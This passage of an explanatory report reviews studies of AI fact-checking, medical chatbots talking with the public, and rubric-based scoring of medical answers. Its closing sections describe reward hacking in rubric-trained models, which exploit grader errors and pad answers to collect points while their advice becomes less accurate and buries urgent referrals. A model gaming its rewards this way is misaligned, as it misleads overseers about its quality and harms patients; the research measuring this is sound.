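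The score of 0.242 also measures how far the participants' slow answers were from the truth, because swapping two values doesn't change their squared difference. Even with up to eight minutes and a search engine, participants did barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every statement. The pilot suggests overconfidence was part of the reason. Accuracy on PolitiFact statements rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, yet squared error tended to increase because participants' confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

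On Fermi questions, the Bayesian regression did better than the model that was given the correct answers and predicted the average response. Other people's answers contain information that the correct answers don't, such as which questions are easy and which mislead most people.

### Why the dataset was a poor test

Evans and colleagues gave three explanations for the weak results, all concerning the data. One was that fast and slow answers were too similar. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so a model had little to predict beyond the first guess. They recommended tasks that need more thought and research, and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly, so that people have a reason to continue. Such tasks would bring back much of the original expense, because at $50 an hour a two-hour judgment costs $100, while eight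 minutes of work costs less than $7. Developers have since found another way to get more use out of experts' time, by having them write scoring criteria, called rubrics, that a model can apply to many answers.

The researchers also could not distinguish real differences between people from chance. They grouped the Fermi participants by their rank on a random half of their answers, then checked how each group did on the other half. The results were compatible with the best two-thirds all being equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on stable differences, such as one person knowing more about sport and another about science, and five answers per person are too few to reveal them. As remedies, they proposed practice questions, clearer wording and many more answers from each participant.

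The answer format made this harder. Participants chose from 20 probability levels, and their answers to true statements mostly fell between 60% and 100%, so even people who thought very differently gave similar numbers. A rating on a wider scale or a written review would contain more information. The researchers had also tried a question that wasn't about objective fact, asking machine learning researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but they got too few responses.

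The researchers' remaining explanation was that the models could not learn from the questions themselves. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models they tried fitted the training examples too closely and did badly on new ones. A system that learns only from other people's answers can't predict anything about a question nobody has answered yet, which would rule out many practical uses. The researchers suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task that suited existing language models. They also wanted to record how people deliberate, including their web searches and reasoning steps. Current language models partly remove this obstacle because they learn a great deal about language and politics from general text before anyone gives them a fact-checking question.

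### Political fact-checking with language models

By 2025, language models could search the web and check a political statement without any special training. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on fire". OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same label as PolitiFact 27% of the time from memory and 77% of the time with web search. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, reached only 42% without search. Search did not help Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 32% without it and 29% with it, and almost never cited a source.

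GPT-4o's improvement came at least partly from finding PolitiFact's own answer. In 46% of cases, the version with search linked to the article in which PolitiFact had rated the claim. DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, and GPT-4o then reached 86% without searching the web, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The researchers concluded that a lack of the right information limits these models more than poor reasoning does. Their results support this for claims that somebody has already checked, but are much weaker evidence about new claims, for which a model would have to do the research behind the verdict itself. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

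Ready-made verdicts are harder to find for fresh news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC stories in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best chatbot answered 95.6% correctly when given five options to choose from. In a smaller test without options, scores fell by 16–17% on average. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source, which agrees with the finding of DeVerna and colleagues. The chatbots were also easy to mislead: when the researchers changed a fact in the question, scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. This weakness matters for political claims because misleading claims often contain a false assumption.

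All of those news questions still had an answer in a published article. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing original research. From February 2026, it asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. It found 39 major errors in five months, many involving fake images or old videos with false captions. Some models gave the right answer once Full Fact's article was online, often citing it. Full Fact did not report how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what ordinary ChatGPT users see.

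In a later Full Fact test, five chatbots answered the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and were usually right. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026) describes one of the mistakes. When asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the answer of 12,210 still included the people who arrived on 1 August, an error a careful human checker would look for.

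Instructions on how to check a claim also help, though less than good sources do. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen and He (2026) turned the published guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP into instructions that a model could consult while it worked. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

Before the American elections of November 2026, researchers reached very different estimates of how often chatbots get political facts wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers about how and when to vote, 13.9% were inaccurate or out of date. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a study by the start-up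 Forum AI that found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. The two studies tested different sets of models and probably differed in their questions and in what they counted as an error, so neither figure should be read as a general error rate for chatbots.

### Predicting the truth and predicting a person's answer

A model can get better at establishing facts without getting better at the task that Evans and colleagues set. If a current model looked up every PolitiFact verdict and predicted the average response to true or false statements, it would score about 0.112 on their data. To do better, it would also need to know how hard each statement was for people to judge, or something about the person answering.

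Expert fact-checkers often reach different conclusions. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied almost 1.7 million requests in which users of the social network X asked the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. For a sample of 100 posts, they found that Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time. A chatbot could therefore often disagree with a particular fact-checker without being less accurate than that fact-checker.

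Some of this disagreement comes from claims that are partly true. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) gives an example in which professionals distinguished "an assault weapons ban" from "a complete gun ban". Fact-checkers have to judge how much such an exaggeration should count against a speaker. PolitiFact's scale also requires judgment, since a "Pants on fire" claim differs from a "False" one only in being ridiculous as well as inaccurate. A model that confuses these two labels may still have the facts right.

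Differences between people are easier to study on X than they were in the 2018 data. X's Community Notes system lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The system applies matrix factorization to these ratings and favours notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used a language model to write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Even a model with perfect information about whether a post was misleading could not predict these ratings well without some information about the raters.

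## Medical advice to the public: what is lost between patient and chatbot

A patient who writes to a chatbot has to choose which symptoms to mention, then understand the reply and act on it. Even a chatbot that has extensive medical knowledge can fail to help if something goes wrong at either stage. In a large randomised trial by Oxford researchers, people who used a chatbot made no better decisions than people who looked things up in their usual way.

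### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all far weaker than the models of late 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, said the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions.

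The success rates therefore describe the chatbots of 2024, but people and newer chatbots may still misunderstand each other in the same ways. A GP who worked on the trial writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that newer versions seem to have the same problems in studies of triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where). That is weaker evidence than a repeat of the trial. The team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

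Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers pooled their lists. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (life-threatening bleeding around the brain). Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

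The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, which produced 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers accepted the answer about conditions if any condition named was on the doctors' list.

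Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate a little under half. Neither chatbot users nor the control group were clearly better at choosing a course of action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

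### Where the right answer got lost

To test the chatbots without users, the researchers gave each one the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. They also searched the users' conversations for every condition the chatbot had mentioned. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
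| Chatbot's messages to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell from 94.9% to about 69% when a user described the case, then to less than 34.5% when the user gave a final answer. More than half of the drop therefore came after the conversation, even though the chatbot had often named a relevant condition. At most about half of the users who saw a correct suggestion repeated it in their final answer.

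Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which favoured long lists because one match was enough. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, whereas a chatbot can easily name several. But users also did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers.

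Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the chatbot needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details could have pointed to gallstones.

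Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can answer such a question correctly without mentioning the real illness. Two users seem to have trusted the chatbot because it sounded human, and one of them remarked on its confidence. Another user withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations they gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others they wrote mainly about a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Users sometimes caught such errors. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

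The most dangerous inconsistency involved the subarachnoid haemorrhage. Two people told GPT-4o about a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Newsmax, the first had written "worst headache ever" and the second had called the headache "terrible". Also, only one of them said the headache had come on suddenly, a warning sign of this kind of bleeding. A doctor would ask about that without waiting for the patient to mention it.

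All the participants were acting out somebody else's illness. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted by CNA, pointed out that people may ask questions differently when their own health is at stake. Someone with real stomach pain knows where it hurts without searching a page of text, but may also be too ill or frightened to describe it well. Real patients can also return to the chatbot as their symptoms change. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks and found that they used chatbots throughout an illness, including to communicate with their doctors and understand medical terms. A single scenario does not measure those benefits, or any harm that builds up over several conversations.

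### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested chatbots on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The chatbots usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a chatbot answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. An exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it, so it cannot test whether a chatbot would get them from a patient.

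Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, though they seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with a scenario and instructions to use plain language and invent nothing. It chose the right course of action in 57.3% of the conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Human participants varied much more. When simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing a course of action, people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.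 Simulated patients are probably too good at reporting the details of the scenario and remembering the chatbot's replies.

### A system that asks the questions

A doctor would not have left the gallstones patient to decide which details mattered. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after reading their referral letters and questioning them, but before examining them. In 66 cases, that diagnosis agreed with the final one. A chatbot can ask questions too, so one that interviewed patients properly might avoid much of the loss in the Oxford trial.

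Google designed its system AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, to work this way. It asks first about the patient's main complaint, then about symptoms and medical history. Between messages it updates a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan, and it uses these to choose the next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. The version Google tested in a clinic used the company's general Gemini 2.5 models with no additional medical training.

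In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them then saw their doctor or nurse practitioner, who received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's medical record and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis.

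AMIE ranked the final diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%. These are good results for a typed conversation, but no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Those diagnoses often rested on the judgment of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the appointment, which could have made the two agree more often. Accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but it tended to be lower than for the others.

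A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was at risk or in distress, but none had to. Brodeur and colleagues report in their preprint that supervisors made remarks to patients on three occasions, one to rule out a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The version in *The Lancet*, dated 8 October 2026 by Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026), has a higher count, which TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives as one hallucination (an invented statement) and clinical clarifications in five cases. A clinician also reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility.

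Reviewers who did not know which answers came from AMIE found no significant difference in quality between its lists of diagnoses and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. Unlike AMIE, which had only the conversation, the clinicians could examine patients in person, read their records and see AMIE's transcript.

However, the study had no comparison group, so the results do not show whether patients received better care with AMIE than they would have without it. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

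Another difference is that a clinician received AMIE's list and decided what to do, whereas users in the Oxford trial had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions themselves. Much of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred at that step. The AMIE results are therefore evidence that a system can collect enough facts by asking, but they provide little evidence about whether patients would make good decisions on their own with its answers.

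There is some evidence that other tools can help patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do, and what care they actually sought, after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health care more appropriately. Symptom checkers usually take the user through a series of questions instead of relying on a free description, which may help explain why this result is more favourable than the Oxford result.

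### What current models ask at first contact

AMIE asks questions because Google's researchers gave it detailed instructions to do so. Hua and colleagues tested whether general models also ask questions when a patient's first message is vague or misleading. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between such a message and a description a clinician could use. On 28 July 2026 they ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases written by doctors, once with no instructions and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

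In one case, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. In later messages, they mention being thirsty, having a "sugar problem", skipping a "shot" and breathing strangely. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that can occur when someone with diabetes lacks insulin. Without the instruction, all three models began with advice on home care and warning signs. One asked no questions, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines.

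In 9 of 12 first replies across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Several of these replies also contained questions, but a sick person might stop reading before reaching them. The models were more careful when the first message was about chest pain, which sounds serious. With the instruction, none of the first replies began with advice. The instruction was less successful at getting the models to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one model asked about major medical conditions in its first reply, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin.

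The researchers then ran the vomiting case and a case of calf pain with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only when asked. Before the script made the patient reveal the skipped insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The models did better on the calf pain. In all six conversations they uncovered the important clue, a long car journey that could have caused a blood clot. In the vomiting case, every model recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the earlier failures came from not asking about it rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

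This is a small demonstration, with four cases and one run per model and condition, and the researchers tested no doctors for comparison. They also point out that the models' final advice was usually cautious. Their results show one way a conversation can go wrong, but not how often this happens to real patients.

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, measured questioning on a larger scale, using simulated patients built from the records of 4,041 emergency department visits. A model playing the triage clinician could see information such as vital signs, but had ten rounds of question and answer to find out about symptoms, medicines and pain. Each model had drawn out about 19% of the available facts after two rounds and about 53% after six, probably because they all began with the same obvious questions. By the tenth round the models ranged from 58% to 68%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 66.1%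 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 63.9%.

Triage is meant to find the facts that affect urgency, not to take a complete history, so missing a third of the facts is not necessarily a failure. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many facts a triage nurse would obtain in the same ten rounds. But the models missed a larger share of the facts about medical history and home medicines, the kind of information that mattered in the vomiting case. GPT-5.6 obtained 53.7% of those facts and Claude Fable 5 obtained 50.6%.

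In a second experiment, the researchers gave every model the same finished conversations and asked how urgent each case was. Claude Fable 5 came closest overall to the urgency levels that hospital staff had recorded. In the first experiment, however, it had drawn out fewer facts than MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, which drew out 67.7%. A model that judges complete cases well is evidently not always as good at questioning patients. Both experiments depend on simulated patients, which the Oxford trial found to be a poor guide to real ones, and real patients may leave out more than simulated ones.

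### How much is reasoning and how much is missing facts

The Oxford figures suggest that participants got the two questions wrong for different reasons. Given the full scenario, the chatbots failed to name a relevant condition only 5% of the time, so most of the participants' failures to name one arose in their exchange with the chatbot or in their choice afterwards. The chatbots were much worse at choosing a course of action. Given the same full scenario, they agreed with the doctors only 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Errors in judging urgency therefore came largely from the models' own reasoning in 2024. They may still do so, since Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in more than half of emergencies.

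In earlier studies that Brodeur and colleagues describe, doctors had to communicate with actors playing patients by text alone, as AMIE did, and AMIE outperformed them at diagnosis and planning. In the Boston clinic, where clinicians worked normally, AMIE did not outperform them. The comparison is rough because the patients and the version of AMIE had also changed, but it suggests that AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was already competitive with a doctor's and that part of the doctors' advantage comes from examining patients and reading their records.

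Getting facts from a patient also requires reasoning, because somebody has to think of the question. The patient in the vomiting case could have typed "diabetes" at any point, so the text format was no obstacle. Asking more questions does not always help. Brodeur and colleagues traced AMIE's list of diagnoses through each conversation. The lists that ended up wrong had not improved as the conversation went on, although AMIE's confidence rose just as it did when it was right. Doctors make a similar mistake when they settle on an explanation too early and stop looking for others.

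Better models could therefore recover many of the missing facts by asking better questions, and reduce the errors about urgency. They could also help with the users' final choice by recommending one course of action instead of listing several possible conditions. A better model still could not press on a painful abdomen through a text chat, or know about an old scan that the patient has forgotten and the model has no access to.

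## Turning medical judgment into a score

To improve a model's medical advice, developers need a way to measure how good it is. Exam questions are easy to mark but are a poor measure of advice in conversation. Doctors can label answers directly, but each label covers only one answer and costs roughly $100, by the 2018 study's estimate. Developers now often ask doctors to write a rubric for each conversation instead, which is a list of criteria with points. A language model, known as a model grader, can then check any number of answers against the rubric, so the doctor has to think through each conversation only once.

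### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, HealthBench, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations imitate a model talking with a member of the public or a health worker. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some were generated by software, others came from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI favored difficult conversations when choosing which to include. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

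Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench questions to test Google's AI search summaries, reports a median of 12 criteria per question (range 2 to 48). About 30% of the criteria described something the answer should avoid.

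The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds the points and divides by the most an answer could earn:

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a parent writes that their ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks what to do. The model replies that fevers are common and usually pass. It tells the parent to keep offering milk, take the temperature again in an hour, call an ambulance if the baby goes limp or struggles to breathe, and otherwise see how things are in the morning. A short rubric might mark this reply as follows.

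| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor should see the baby today | +10 | No |
| Names warning signs that call for an ambulance | +4 | Yes |
| Explains how to care for the baby at home | +3 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Advises waiting to see whether the fever passes | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 4 + 3 + 3 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 20, or 20%. A low score is right, because a baby this young can have a serious infection with few signs other than fever. But if the doctor had not thought of the last criterion, the same reply would have scored 50%, even though it never sends the baby to a doctor. If the reply had recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, it would still have scored 20%, because no criterion mentions the dose.

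### How well the grader and the doctors agree

OpenAI checked its grader by asking doctors to mark a large set of answers against the 34 consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 marks by 186 doctors. Usually two doctors marked each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of these pairings.

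OpenAI compared the grader with the doctors using a measure called macro F1. For the mark "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" marks that the doctor agreed with, and recall is the share of the doctor's "met" marks that the grader also gave. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader cannot do well just by giving the more common mark. The doctors marked 77% of cases as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

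GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 cases. Doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. As a grader, GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another. That is enough to rank models whose scores are well apart, since chance errors tend to cancel out over thousands of criteria, though errors that always favour the same style of answer remain.

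Little of the disagreement between doctors came from some being stricter than others. The identity of the doctor explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the criterion being applied explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. When the only uncertainty was an open medical question, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Missing information may therefore cause some of the disagreement that seems to reflect the lack of an agreed right answer. But this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No doctor marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual doctors being inconsistent.

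Agreement can be higher with other criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports a macro F1 of 0.844 between its grader and one group of doctors, and 0.808 with another, over 82,500 decisions. Raters also seem to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), they agreed more reliably on criteria written for a specific case than on several general ratings, such as how clearly a doctor had explained things.

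In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), Heerschap, Foote and colleagues asked a model to give triage advice a broad rating from 1 to 6. Its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.19 with those of clinicians, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. This figure may understate how useful the model was, because the clinicians gave one of the two tools being rated an average of 5.75, which left little variation for the model to match. Still, the low correlation is a reason not to assume that a model that can check an answer against a list can also judge the answer as a whole.

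### What the scores mean

The Decoder reports that doctors' unaided answers scored lowest when OpenAI compared them with answers from its September 2024 models, although doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors. The scoring method may explain part of that lead, because answers earn rubric points for covering many topics, while a doctor typing a reply may mention only the two that matter most.

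A newer test, HealthBench Professional, uses real chats between clinicians and models and adjusts the scores for length, so that a model gains less by writing more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for the model of that name, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested all the models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Astra improved on its predecessor by 2.9 points, much less than it did on some tests with checkable answers. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. The two scales are not comparable, but the contrast is consistent with mathematical skill carrying over only partly to medical advice.

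A score of 63% does not mean that 63% of the answers were safe. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics catch serious mistakes. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and to questions from two other medical tests, and had a second model insert one error into a copy of each answer, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needed care. A panel that included doctors, medical students and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers and judged in 80.3% of the reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

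On all three tests, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. If a tie counts as half a success, HealthBench favoured the original in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional did hardly better than chance. Its rubrics averaged 2.16 criteria per question, against 11.45 for HealthBench, so they were less likely to mention the fact that the error changed. The rubrics were better at catching advice that was not urgent enough than wrong doses or numerical cut-offs, although the reviewers had agreed strongly that errors in doses and cut-offs could change a patient's care. A rubric writer can predict that urgency will matter in a case, but can hardly list every wrong number a model might produce.

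Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, the method selected the planted error for checking 88.7% of the time and flagged it in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, but the researchers did not check.

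### Training on rubrics

Developers also use rubrics to train models by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method they use for mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to the same medical question, and a grader scores each one against the rubric, as an answer key would be used in mathematics. The program then adjusts the model towards the answers that scored above the group's average and away from those that scored below it.

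A rubric has several advantages over a single label per case. A label such as "emergency department" shows only whether the final recommendation was right, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that such a signal carries no information about the quality of the reasoning behind an answer. A rubric gives partial credit, so a model that never gets everything right can still learn from its better attempts. It can also reward two very different answers if both contain what the patient needs.

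The largest gain is the expert time saved. In one experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), each training run had 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, for a total of 153,600 answers to score. Having experts judge them at $100 each would have cost more than $15 million per run.

However, models rather than doctors sometimes write the training rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model wrote the criteria from a question and a reference answer, and labeled each one essential, important, optional or "pitfall". RubricHub, a large collection used in several of the experiments below, also consists of model-generated rubrics. Such rubrics cost little but may contain less of the expert deliberation that made the method attractive.

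Training on rubrics raises scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a small open model called Qwen3-8B improved from 31.4% to 36.4% on HealthBench after training on medical rubrics. With separate training for writing, dialogue and science, its average over seven tests rose from 44.0% to 50.4%. It is less clear whether a patient would be better off with the trained model.

### How a model learns to collect points

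A model can raise its rubric score without giving better advice, for example by exploiting the grader's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with either a weak or a strong grader and had three more capable models check the grades. Among the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% as medical training continued. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

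Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes. Sometimes they accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Other times they gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the specific claim. The model trained with the weak grader also later lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench.

Rubrics also leave things out, and better graders do not fix that. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model trained with the strong grader against the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

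The researchers suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In their data, 90.2% of the points were for including facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 8.6% were for being correct or leaving something out. A model can include more facts by writing more, but longer answers also contained more false claims. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the balance of points caused the decline.

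*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. In the fever example, a model that drops the advice to wait until morning scores 50%, even though it still doesn't send the baby to a doctor. To earn the ten points for sending the baby to a doctor, it has to identify the fever as dangerous because of the baby's age. Tips about milk and thermometers are much easier to produce, and the points for them can make up for the ten it misses.

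The researchers checked this incentive before training a model, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. The table gives its scores on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which the researchers call coverage, and on the consensus criteria, which they call appropriateness. The consensus criteria mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

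| Qwen3-4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the usual sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on rewritten groups with a failure condition | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the usual summed score raised coverage by about five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the two consensus criteria. One of these was that the answer should not bury the referral in long text. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone was not the cause.

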